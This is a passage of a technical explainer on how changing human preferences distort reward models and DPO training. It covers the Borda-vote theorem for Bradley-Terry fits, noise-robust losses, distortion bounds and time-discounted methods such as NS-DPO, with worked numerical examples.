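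Noise is a weaker explanation for the growth in errors. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later sessions. In C4, the error rate rose with the number of comparisons since training for models trained on session 1, 3 or 4. For session 2, the rise was not quite statistically significant. A regression in the appendix also finds a small rise in C1, the most stable group, for models trained on any of the first three sessions. Some participants therefore probably changed how they chose, even over a few days.

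Whether an AI system should follow such a change is a separate question. People in C1 and C2 used fewer features as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired and taking shortcuts, in which case a developer might prefer their earlier answers. The participants may also have been working out what they really cared about, in which case the later answers are better, but their choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

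### Telling change from noise

Suppose a developer finds that a user has picked the detailed answer in 65.2% of comparisons. At least three explanations fit this figure exactly: the preference reversal in the running example, a steady but weak preference, or a steady strong preference with 30% of the choices recorded in reverse. Other kinds of data can help distinguish them.

| Explanation | Two answers differ, both from before the 70% mark | Two answers differ, one from each side of the mark | Average response time (model units) |
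|---|---|---|---|
| Gap reverses from +2 to −2 | 21% | 79% | 0.190 |
| Constant gap of 0.63 | 45% | 45% | 0.242 |
| Constant gap of +2, 30% of labels flipped | 45% | 45% | 0.190 |

Timestamps require the least effort of these. Under either noise explanation, the user's choices contradict the static fit equally often every month, but a preference reversal raises the rate from 12% to 88%.

Dating preference data doesn't help if the model can't use the dates properly. Son and colleagues added the time step to the prompt when training a language model on opinions that shifted gradually from one country's to another's. This didn't meaningfully improve on a method that ignored dates. The test came one step after the last date in the training data, so the model had to extrapolate the trend.

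Repeated questions make the comparison cleaner because the same pair of answers appears each time. Repeats within a session measure noise, because preferences have little time to change. Repeats between sessions reflect both noise and change. More disagreement between sessions than within them suggests that something changed, though perhaps only the person's mood that day. Mood should cause about as much disagreement after two days as after two months, whereas a lasting drift causes more as the interval grows. The kidney study included both kinds of repeat, but its stability score pools them.

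Response times offer information that choices don't. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a standard model from psychology in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. A large reward gap leads to a quick decision, and a near-tie takes longer. If we record each choice as +1 or −1, the model implies that

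reward gap = ½ × average choice / average response time.

When preferences are fixed, this formula gives the same gap as the choice probabilities, but when preferences reverse, the two differ. In the running example, the average choice is 0.305 and the average response time is 0.190, so the formula gives 0.80, the time-average gap. The static fit gives 0.63 because it uses only the choices, which are mixed, and not the response times, which show that the user was rarely undecided. With more complicated drift, the formula still gives an average of the gaps, but it gives more weight to dates when the user answered slowly.

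In data from 42 people choosing between pairs of food items, response times helped a model predict the choices of people it had not seen in training. After 16 example choices, its accuracy was 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without them. The experiment covered differences between people, not changes in one person's preferences over time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to collect reliably. People can also be slow for reasons unrelated to their preferences, such as reading a long answer or checking their phone. As the table shows, response times can't distinguish a reversal from flipped labels, so dates are still necessary.

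Developers can also ask people to explain their choices, which is the only one of these methods that could distinguish fatigue from reflection, but self-reports can be unreliable. Participants who finished all five kidney sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched the weights inferred from their choices least well in C1 and C2, the groups with the most consistent answers. These participants relied on few features but reported that more of them mattered. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words. Participants were also asked only at the end, so their answers couldn't show when or why anyone's priorities had changed.

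### Scale and taste in choice modelling

Researchers who model consumer and travel choices have argued about a version of this problem for decades. They call β the "scale" and the weights on features "tastes". In a 1993 paper in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, Swait and Louviere proposed a test for comparing two sets of choice data. The analyst fits each set separately, then fits both together with the same tastes but different scales, and checks whether the joint model fits significantly worse. If it doesn't, a difference in noise is enough to explain the difference between the sets.

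A developer could run the same test on early and late comparisons. Suppose a user's fitted weights on detail and citations change from (2, 1) to (1, 0.5). A lower β would explain this perfectly, but so would the user caring half as much about both. Choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, though both rank answers the same way. If the weights instead change to (−2, 1), no positive scale factor can connect them to the original weights, so the user's tastes must have changed.

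The dispute is about data with no such known dividing line. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig et al., 2010) introduced a model in which both scale and tastes vary randomly between people, and compared it with simpler models on ten datasets. Many later studies used it to estimate how much of the variation between people was due to scale. Hess and Rose (2012) argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this is impossible. Only the product of scale and taste affects choices, so any random variation in scale is also correlated variation in tastes. They attribute the newer models' better fit to more flexible distributions.

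Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, illustrate the point with people buying energy-efficient appliances. Suppose an analyst finds a correlation of 0.3 between how strongly buyers respond to rebates and how strongly they respond to cheap loans. Some buyers may like every kind of incentive, some may dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates, and some may simply choose less randomly, which makes all their weights larger (a difference in scale). The data show only the combined effect. A model that allows only scale as a source of correlation will attribute the whole correlation to scale.

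Hess and Rose's argument is convincing, and it applies equally to variation between dates. If a developer lets both β and the reward vary at random over time but doesn't use the dates, the split between them will depend on the distributions the developer assumed. Hess and Rose exempt models that link scale to something the analyst has measured, though unmodelled differences in taste can still distort those models. They also think it should be possible to separate scale from taste when a second kind of measurement depends on the scale. In reward learning, the date is a measured variable that scale can be linked to, and response times could supply the second kind of measurement.

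### Treating a change of mind as a labelling error

Several training methods try to correct for noisy labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded preference has the same chance ε of being the wrong way round, where ε is known and below one half. If ℓ(chosen, rejected) is the usual DPO loss for a comparison, their robust loss is

[(1 − ε) × ℓ(chosen, rejected) − ε × ℓ(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε).

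Subtracting the second term cancels the average effect of the flipped labels. The expected loss then equals its value with clean labels, so the fit converges to the true reward. In experiments on film reviews and chatbot conversations, Chowdhury and colleagues randomly flipped labels and found that their method performed better than standard DPO under heavy noise.

But the method gives the wrong result if the contradictory labels come from a change in preference. In the running example, the pooled choices are exactly what a constant gap of +2 would produce with 30% of the labels flipped. A developer who set ε to 0.3 would therefore recover the user's old gap of +2, because the correction treats the change of mind as labelling errors. The uncorrected estimate of 0.63 was closer to the current gap of −2.

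Smaller corrections have the same effect to a lesser degree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.05 to 0.2 as the range for most real annotation noise. Setting ε to 0.2 would raise the fitted gap from 0.63 to 1.12. Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on data held out from training. If the developer picks the held-out comparisons at random, 70% of them also predate the reversal, so they don't favour the current preference either.

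The robust loss always fits the preference that produced most of the comparisons. If 60% of them came from after the reversal, setting ε to 0.4 would correctly recover −2. With an even split, ε would have to be 0.5, and the formula would divide by zero.

An older variant, conservative DPO, adds the two loss terms instead of subtracting one from the other. With ε = 0.3, it would reduce the fitted gap from 0.63 to 0.24, but the sign would still be wrong.

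Keswani and colleagues suggest using noise-robust methods when choices are erratic and reweighting the data when preferences have legitimately changed. This is sensible, but the developer needs to know which is happening, possibly for each user separately. Screening annotators raises the same difficulty. A developer who discards people with a low estimated β may remove someone who changed their mind once, for a good reason, along with people who click at random.

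### Training a policy on a deflated reward

Multiplying all the rewards by 0.31 makes no difference when the developer only picks the best of several answers, but in training with a KL penalty it has the same effect as making the penalty about three times as strong. Suppose the reference model produces detailed and brief answers equally often, and the penalty weight τ is 1. A policy trained on the earliest reward, with a gap of 2, gives detailed answers 88% of the time. A policy trained on the static fit gives them 65% of the time, so it stays closer to the reference model.

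A developer who found that the policy gave detailed answers too rarely could lower τ to 0.31, which would bring their share back up to 88%. But τ applies to every prompt. Suppose the user also has a steady preference, with a gap of 2, for one style of code over another. Drift hasn't shrunk this gap, so the lower τ would raise the preferred style's share from 88% to 99.8%. Rescaling all the rewards by a common factor has the same drawback, because it can undo only uniform shrinkage, and drift shrinks some gaps more than others.

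Uneven shrinkage also distorts trade-offs. If the user cared equally about detail and politeness at first and only the preference about detail reversed, the fit may give detail much less weight than politeness. The policy would then sacrifice detail for politeness, although the user has strong preferences about both throughout.

The smaller gap partly protects a user whose preference has reversed. With τ = 1, the policy trained on the static fit still gives the brief answer 35% of the time, compared with 12% after a flip correction that restores the old gap of 2. This protection almost disappears when the penalty is weak. Son and colleagues use τ = 0.1 in their language-model experiments, and at that value a fitted gap of 0.63 makes 99.8% of the answers detailed.

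## Time as hidden context and the implicit Borda vote

When a user compares more than two options, drift can shrink the reward gaps and also lead a static fit to rank first an option that was never the user's favourite. This follows from a theorem showing that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options the way a points-based election would. When preferences change over time, the user's preferences at each date act as a ballot.

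### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive as input. Its examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator was applying, and the date. Annotators' preferences may depend on the day of the week or the month of the year. Even if the log has a timestamp for every comparison, the date is hidden context when the reward model does not receive it.

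In the formal model, the reward u(a, z) depends on the option a and on a hidden context z, which varies from one comparison to the next. A person picks whichever option has the higher reward in the current context, or chooses either with equal probability if they tie. The reward model is not given z, so for each pair it can learn only p̄(a, b), the probability of choosing a over b averaged over contexts.

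This seems to leave no room for noisy choices, but z can include the noise. If z consists of the date plus a random disturbance to each option's reward, and the disturbances follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices at each date follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. When date t supplies a share w_t of the comparisons for every pair, the average is

p̄(a, b) = Σ w_t p_t(a, b),

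where p_t(a, b) is the choice probability at date t.

### The Borda theorem

The Borda score of an option is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted the corresponding voting rule in the eighteenth century. Under that rule, each voter ranks the n candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. A candidate's Borda score is its average points per voter divided by n − 1.

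Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons, compares every pair of options equally often and with the same mix of dates, and lets the model assign any reward to each option. Then, by the theorem, the fitted reward of a is higher than that of b exactly when a has the higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which starts from the expected logistic loss. If r(a) increases slightly, the loss changes at the rate

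Σ [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p̄(a, b)],

where the sum runs over all the other options b. At the minimum this rate is zero for every option, so

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p̄(a, b) = (n − 1) × Borda(a).

The fitted model therefore predicts the right average win rate for every option, although it may be wrong about individual pairs. Adding σ(r(a) − r(a)) = ½ to both sides turns the left side into f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all options b, including a itself. The function f is the same for every option and always increases with t. One option therefore has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score, which completes the proof.

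The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, quote the condition that guarantees finite rewards, which is that however we divide the options into two groups, some option in the second group has beaten some option in the first at least once. Otherwise at least one reward gap grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues cover such cases by adding a small penalty on large rewards, and the theorem still holds.

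Since p̄ is an average over dates, so is the Borda score:

Borda(a) = Σ w_t Borda_t(a).

In effect, each date submits a ballot, and the share of comparisons that the developer collected then sets the ballot's weight.

The result is older than the model's usual name. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the model in the late 1920s and fitted it by maximum likelihood to the 1924 New York chess tournament (*Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players*, 2026). His paper, published in English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (Zermelo, 2001), begins with tournaments in which all players meet equally often and the organisers rank them by games won. His method produces the same ranking in that case. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, describes the paper as far ahead of its time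 and says the field then lay mostly dormant for about 25 years.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, independently rediscovered the proof's central equation, but they all assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the choices. The closest precedent for the modern theorem is *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009), and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF. The modern theorem holds even when the choices don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, so it also applies to choices pooled across dates.

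### A winner that was never the favourite

Suppose a user compares four answers. At date 1, which supplies 55% of the comparisons, the user ranks them A, B, C, D. At date 2, which supplies the other 45%, the ranking is C, B, D, A. The user never makes a mistake, and the developer compares all six pairs equally often at both dates.

| Answer | Utility at date 1 | Utility at date 2 | Time-average utility | Borda score | Fitted reward |
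|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5.50 | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | −1.52 |

A beats each of the others in 55% of comparisons, so its Borda score is 0.55. B beats A 45% of the time, C 55% of the time and D every time, so its Borda score is 0.67. The fit therefore ranks B first, although B was not the favourite at either date. C is the current favourite, and A has the highest time-average utility. The fitted rewards also predict that the user will choose B over A 60% of the time, but the true figure is 45%.

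If the reference model produces all four answers equally often and the penalty weight τ is 0.1, a policy trained on these rewards gives B 75% of the time, C 23% and A 1%.

A loses because Borda scores depend on ranks. Its utility of 10 at date 1 earns three points, one for each answer below it, and a utility of 2.1 would have earned the same. B ranks second at both dates and gets two points each time. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and mention the classic complaint that Borda scoring rewards bland options.

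B's win also depends on including D, the worst answer, in the comparisons. B beats D at both dates, whereas A beats D only at date 1. If the developer removed D, A would come first with a score of 0.55, ahead of B with 0.50 and C with 0.45. A would also come first if D made up less than about 7% of the draws, assuming the developer draws answers at random for comparison and the other three are equally common.

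Shirali and colleagues checked how often rankings are this sensitive, using political groups instead of dates. They estimated each group's rewards from its answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions. For 20% of the questions, a different mix of alternatives changed the Borda ranking, and for 9% it changed the top choice. Language models make the problem worse because they can produce many paraphrases of one answer. Every extra copy of D would add to B's lead over A. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide which answers count as close.

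The example assumes that the user is perfectly consistent. If the utilities were instead Bradley-Terry rewards, with the usual noise in the choices, A would beat B by a Borda score of 0.62 to 0.58. Noise helps A because narrow preferences, such as D over A at date 2, then count for less than a full point. If all the utilities were twice as large, the user would make fewer errors and B would win again, by 0.64 to 0.57. A reward fitted to a very decisive person's choices is therefore especially unlikely to reflect how strong each preference was.

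Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority label. Halpern and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, the fit reproduces the date 1 ranking exactly and date 2 has no influence, because the 55% of labels from date 1 are the majority on every pair where the dates disagree.

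Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that annotators can gain under Borda voting by misreporting their preferences. At date 2, the user could move C to the top by falsely claiming to prefer D to B. That would cut B's score to 0.52, below A's 0.55 and C's 0.63.

### When the fit agrees with the time average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the options' deviations from their own averages are independent and have the same distribution, and that distribution meets a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform distributions do. Suppose A has a higher average than B. Because their deviations have the same distribution, A beats any third option at least as often as B does. A also beats B more than half the time, so A has the higher Borda score.

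Preference drift satisfies this condition if each answer's appeal varies around its own average, independently of the others and by a similar amount. Most changes of taste don't happen that way. When a user tires of detail, all detailed answers lose appeal together, and the longest probably lose the most. In the four-answer example, A's utility changes by 10 between the dates, while B's stays the same.

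A violation of the condition may still do little harm. Shirali and colleagues describe three groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The groups could equally be one reader in three periods of equal length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, yet the fit ranks medium first, which Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion". But the fitted reward for medium summaries is only 0.013 higher than for the others. Even with τ = 0.1, the policy would write medium summaries 36% of the time and each of the other kinds 32% of the time.

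Changing the fitting method can't fix the general problem. The running example showed that undated choices don't determine the size of the time-average gap, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they don't always determine which option has the higher average either. If we treat the two halves of a record as the contexts, B's advantage over A in their first scenario is 3 in the first half and −1 in the second. In their second scenario, it is 1 and then −3. The user picks B exactly half the time in both scenarios, but the average favours B in the first and A in the second.

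Dates wouldn't help with this user, who picks B throughout the first half and A throughout the second in either scenario, but they would help with a noisier one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user picks B 95% of the time when its advantage is 3 and only 73% of the time when its advantage is 1. A developer with many comparisons from each half could therefore estimate the strength of the preferences from how often the user mistakenly picks the less preferred option.

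### New answers and old answers

The theorem requires the mix of dates to be the same for every pair. This condition often fails, because nobody can compare an answer before it exists.

Suppose a developer releases a new chatbot just as the user in the running example starts to prefer brief answers. At every date, the user likes the new chatbot's detailed answers exactly as much as the old one's. The old detailed answer is compared with the brief one throughout the record, so its fitted gap over the brief answer is 0.63. The new detailed answer is compared with the brief one only after the reversal, when the user picks the detailed answer 12% of the time, so its fitted gap is −2. If the developer never compares the two detailed answers directly, the fit puts the old one 2.63 above the new one, although the user has no preference between them. The difference arises because only the old detailed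 answer was compared with the brief one while the user still preferred detail.

The opposite error would occur just as easily if the user had started to like detail instead, and the new answer would look better than an equally good old one. A developer could reduce both errors by comparing old and new answers directly, or by continuing to collect comparisons for the old ones.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. They see no obvious way to extend the Borda theorem to pairs that are not drawn independently. The leaderboard may therefore partly reflect when each model competed, though the stable order of unchanged models suggests this effect was small in 2024.

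Sampling error can also change the ranking when data is limited. With 16 comparisons of each pair in the four-answer example, C would finish ahead of B about a third of the time. Separating them by two standard errors takes about 600 comparisons of each pair. Language-model developers rarely have more than a few labels for any pair of answers, so they rely on a model that generalises from one pair to another.

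### Losing a unanimous vote

If each option's reward can be fitted independently, an option that the user prefers to another at every date always has the higher Borda score, so the fit ranks it higher. This property, called unanimity, is no longer guaranteed in real reward models, because they compute all rewards from shared parameters.

Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are weighted sums of features. When such a reward is fitted with the logistic loss, or with any of a wide range of other losses, it can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less. This can happen even if the training data include every annotator's verdict on every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to more flexible reward models.

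Drift can produce the same failure with just two features. Suppose the user's reward rises by 6 for each extra level of detail and by 2 for each extra citation during the first 70% of the comparisons. After that, it falls by 2 for each. The developer compares only answers that differ by one level of detail or by one citation. The fitted weights are then 1.02 for detail and 0.63 for citations.

An answer with one more level of detail and two fewer citations than another has an advantage of 6 − 4 = 2 before the change and −2 + 4 = 2 after it, so the user always prefers it. But the fit gives it an advantage of 1.02 − 1.26 = −0.24 and ranks it lower. The early preference for detail was three times as strong as the one for citations, but the fit again captures only part of that difference because choice probabilities are capped.

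This error is easy to correct. If just 2% of the comparisons tested this trade-off directly, the fit would rank the two answers correctly. But the developer would need to know which trade-offs to test, and a reward model for a chatbot has far more than two features.

### Measuring hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning to find out how much hidden context affects a dataset. Instead of one reward, the model estimates a distribution of rewards for each answer. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

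P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads the probability over ten fixed reward levels.

The researchers summarise the result with an explained-variance score:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers).

The score is 1 when the answers explain all the variation in reward, and low when much of the variation comes from something missing from the model's input.

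This was tested on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When a developer combines the two sets without recording which criterion applied, the criterion becomes hidden context.

| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
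| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the combined data the lowest score, so the method detected the missing criterion without being told about it. But the researchers had to make the criterion harder to guess, because most prompts in the original harmlessness set were attempts to provoke harmful answers, and a model could infer the criterion from the prompt. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the original criterion, it agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time, which the researchers say is similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators.

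Prompts can also reveal dates. A question about a newly released phone shows roughly when the user asked it, and a flexible reward model could learn to use such clues. Drift in general preferences about tone or length would be harder to infer from the prompt.

A developer could repeat the experiment with months instead of criteria, training one model on each month's labels and another on all the labels together. A lower r² for the combined data would be only weak evidence of drift on its own. A change of annotators would also lower it, and the scores of 0.77 and 0.89 show that r² can be well below 1 even when all the labels follow one criterion. The prediction formula treats the rewards of A and B as independent, whereas a change of taste shifts the rewards of many answers at once. With only two options, r² isn't determined, because the data determine only the ratio inside Φ.

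Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the estimated distributions to score answers. They judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of its mean, which penalises answers that do badly in some contexts. They tested this on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25% of the pairs, compared with 13% for the cautious ten-level model. The cautious model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

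Applying the same caution to dates would favour answers that the user never dislikes much. In the four-answer example, it would select B by design, because B's utility never falls below 2. Whether the user's past preferences should be protected in this way, or counted at all, is a separate moral question.

### How much utility the vote can cost

Gölz and colleagues measure the harm from Borda-type fits by their distortion. They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with rationality coefficient β. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the trained policy. Distortion is this ratio in the worst possible population. A distortion of 3 means the trained policy may achieve only a third of the average utility that was possible.

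| Setting | Distortion of a Borda-type fit |
|---|---|
| Random pairing, no KL limit | at least about β when β is large; at most about β²/4 |
| Random pairing, with a KL limit | can grow exponentially with β |
| Correlated pairing, with a KL limit | can be arbitrarily large at any β |
| Choices without errors, no KL limit | infinite |

The exact upper bound in the first row is [(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)]². Gölz and colleagues suggest β = 4.6 as an example, which gives an upper bound of 5.5. At this β, people comparing the best and worst possible options pick the worst 1% of the time. They also prove that no method using one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below 2.34 at this β when there are many options. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this figure. It looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer to those of any other policy at least half the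 time, without using a reward function.

The same mathematics applies to one person whose preferences change, if each undated comparison comes from a randomly drawn date. Average utility then becomes time-average utility, with each date weighted by its share of the comparisons. At β = 4.6, a policy that always gives the top-ranked answer achieves at least 18% of the best possible time-average utility, however the preferences changed. A developer with enough dated comparisons can do better than the 2.34 limit by fitting each date separately.

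These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. In the four-answer example, choosing B instead of A reduces the time-average utility by a factor of 2.75, from 5.5 to 2. If the user's choices were slightly noisy, as in the version with doubled utilities, β would be 20 on the 0-to-1 scale and the upper bound would be 100.

The proof of the 2.34 limit uses a small minority who care intensely about one option and a large majority who mildly prefer anything else. For a single user, the minority could be one month of serious illness, when medical answers matter enormously, and the majority could be the years afterward, when they are a slight nuisance. A static fit counts few votes for medical answers and can't measure how much was at stake.

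The exponential losses under a KL limit have another cause. Gölz and colleagues describe a case in which most comparisons involve an answer that the reference model almost never gives. The KL limit puts that answer out of the policy's reach, so the policy must choose between two others, which the fit has ranked mainly by how well they did against the unreachable one. Old preference data could create this situation if most comparisons involve a retired chatbot's style that the current chatbot rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the reference model.

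None of these bounds limits the loss under current preferences. In the running example, let the preferred answer have a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0, with β = 2 so that the reward gaps are +2 and −2 as before. Without a KL limit, the policy always gives detailed answers. Its time-average utility is 0.7, the best any fixed policy can achieve, so there is no loss by this measure, but its utility to the user today is 0.

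## Discounting old data: lag, bias and variance

A developer who knows when people made their choices can give recent comparisons more weight. The estimate then follows the current preference more closely, but it is noisier because it effectively uses less data. How much to discount depends on how fast the preference changes and how quickly new comparisons arrive.

### Windows and exponential weights

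A pooled fit, the kind discussed so far, gives every comparison the same weight. A sliding-window fit uses only the comparisons from the last w steps, where a step might be a day or a week. An exponentially weighted fit keeps all the comparisons but multiplies each one's weight by a forgetting factor γ < 1 for every step of its age. With γ = 0.8, a comparison made ten steps ago counts about a tenth as much as a new one.

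Unequal weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. Its effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which equals the number of comparisons when all the weights are equal. With m comparisons per step and a long record, exponential weights give m(1 + γ)/(1 − γ). For m = 20 and γ = 0.8, that is 180.

Suppose the 1,000 comparisons in the running example arrive over 100 steps, ten at a time, and the user's taste reverses after step 70.

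| Fit | Effective sample size | Weight on comparisons from before the reversal | Limit of the fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1,000 | 70% | 0.63 |
| γ = 0.99 | 924 | 59% | 0.27 |
| γ = 0.95 | 385 | 21% | −0.95 |
| γ = 0.8 | 90 | 0.1% | −1.99 |
| Last 30 steps only | 300 | 0% | −2.00 |

The 30-step window does best because its length happens to match the time since the reversal. With a 60-step window, half the comparisons would be out of date and the fitted gap would be zero. The fit with γ = 0.8 has almost the right limit, but with only 90 effective comparisons its standard error is about 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the 30-step window.

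If a preference reverses but stays equally strong, an exponentially weighted fit changes sign once new comparisons carry half the weight. This takes roughly 0.69/(1 − γ) steps, which is about three for γ = 0.8 and 14 for γ = 0.95.

### The best memory for steady drift

If the preference moves gradually, there is a formula for the best forgetting factor γ. Suppose the reward gap between two answers changes by v at every step, and the developer wants to estimate the gap at the next step. The weighted average age of the comparisons is h = 1/(1 − γ), which we call the memory of the fit. The estimate roughly matches the gap as it was h steps ago, so it is off by about vh. Collecting more comparisons per step doesn't reduce this lag.

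The random error does depend on the amount of data. Let s² be the variance for a single comparison, which in the Bradley-Terry model is 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is the choice probability. It is 4 for a near-tie and 9.5 for a gap of 2. The effective sample size is about 2mh, so the variance of the estimate is about s²/(2mh). Adding the squared bias gives

expected squared error ≈ v²h² + s²/(2mh).

A longer memory increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives 2v²h = s²/(2mh²), so the best memory is

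h = (s²/(4mv²))^(1/3).

With v = 0.02, m = 20 and s² = 4, the best memory is 5 steps, which means γ = 0.8. The bias is then 0.1 and the variance 0.02, for a typical error of √0.03 = 0.17. If the developer pooled 100 steps instead, the variance would be only 0.002, but the average comparison would be 50.5 steps old and the bias would be about 1. (The calculation treats the logistic curve as straight, so it is reliable only when gaps are fairly small.)

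A sliding window does as well as exponential weighting under steady drift. A nine-step window gives the data the same average age as exponential weights with γ = 0.8, and the same effective sample size of 180.

More data helps less when preferences drift. Eight times as many comparisons per step would cut the typical error by a factor of 2, compared with 2.8 if preferences were fixed. Adding older comparisons to a record already much longer than h makes almost no difference.

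The developer doesn't need a precise value for v. Doubling the memory from its best length raises the typical error by 29%, and halving it raises the error by 19%, so any γ from 0.6 to 0.9 would be reasonable in the example. Discounting increases the error more when the preference isn't changing. With v = 0, a five-step memory gives a typical error of 0.14, about three times the 0.045 from pooling all 100 steps.

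The developer could also fit a straight line to the gap over time and use its latest value. This removes the lag under steady drift but quadruples the variance for a given window. Over 100 steps of the example, the typical error would be 0.09, lower than the best exponential weighting achieves, but the line would overshoot if the user's preference stopped moving.

### Exponential weights in DPO

Son and colleagues apply exponential weights to direct preference optimisation in a method they call non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. If people will use the policy at date T, the loss is

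L = − Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected),

where t is the date of each comparison. Each comparison still pushes the policy towards the chosen answer, but the push is weaker for older comparisons. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

The theoretical analysis splits the error in the same way as the formula above. We can write the difference between a recorded choice and its probability under today's reward as

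(choice − probability at date t) + (probability at date t − probability at date T).

The first part is random and produces what Son and colleagues call the learning error. The second comes from the change in preference and produces the tracking error. To limit the tracking error, they assume a variation budget V, an upper limit on the total distance that the reward parameters move over the whole record. They then set

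γ = 1 − √(V/(dT)),

where d is the number of features. This corresponds to a memory of √(dT/V) steps. In the steady-drift example, d = 1, T = 100 and V = 2, so the formula gives 7.1 steps, fairly close to the best value of 5.

Their main theorem bounds regret, the expected reward lost at date T compared with the best policy for that date. With n comparisons, the bound is of order d × √V × n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences are fixed. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data with drift and four times as much without it.

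The theorem assumes that the policy's scores are weighted sums of features, that every step supplies a similar number of comparisons, and that the developer knows V. A developer rarely knows V in advance.

The theorem's bound also can't hold for every change that the budget allows. Suppose the user's taste reverses once, after the last comparison but before date T. The budget stays the same however long the record is, so the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. But no number of earlier choices could reveal the reversal, so the actual regret doesn't shrink. One step of the proof in effect spreads the drift over the whole record, and this step fails for changes near the end. The result is more plausible for gradual drift or for changes long before T.

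### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested the method on a small artificial problem with 16 possible responses and eight reward weights. Each of the 100 time steps supplied 20 comparisons. The weights stayed fixed for 33 time steps, rotated by a quarter turn over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO ranked over 80% of test pairs correctly at time step 101 for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did clearly worse. A sliding window eventually matched NS-DPO but needed more training steps, and its accuracy fell when the window was long enough to include conflicting preferences.

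The wide range of good values for γ is encouraging, but it is partly a result of the experiment's design. The reward didn't change during the last 34 steps, so a short memory caused no lag. At γ = 0.5 the effective sample size was only about 60, but that was apparently enough to rank most pairs with eight weights.

The other experiments fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. In one, simulated opinions on global issues shifted from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The data included only responses whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. NS-DPO was right on more than 60% of test pairs, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore dates. Adding dates to the prompt failed here, even though opinions had settled by the last third of the record.

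In the experiment that switched from one reward model to another, NS-DPO gained its lead of up to 20 percentage points when the switch came late and the two models disagreed on most pairs. It did so because it gives newer comparisons more weight. When the switch comes at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons carry the new labels, but with γ = 0.95 they receive about 65% of the weight. NS-DPO and ordinary DPO performed about equally well when the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and when there was no switch.

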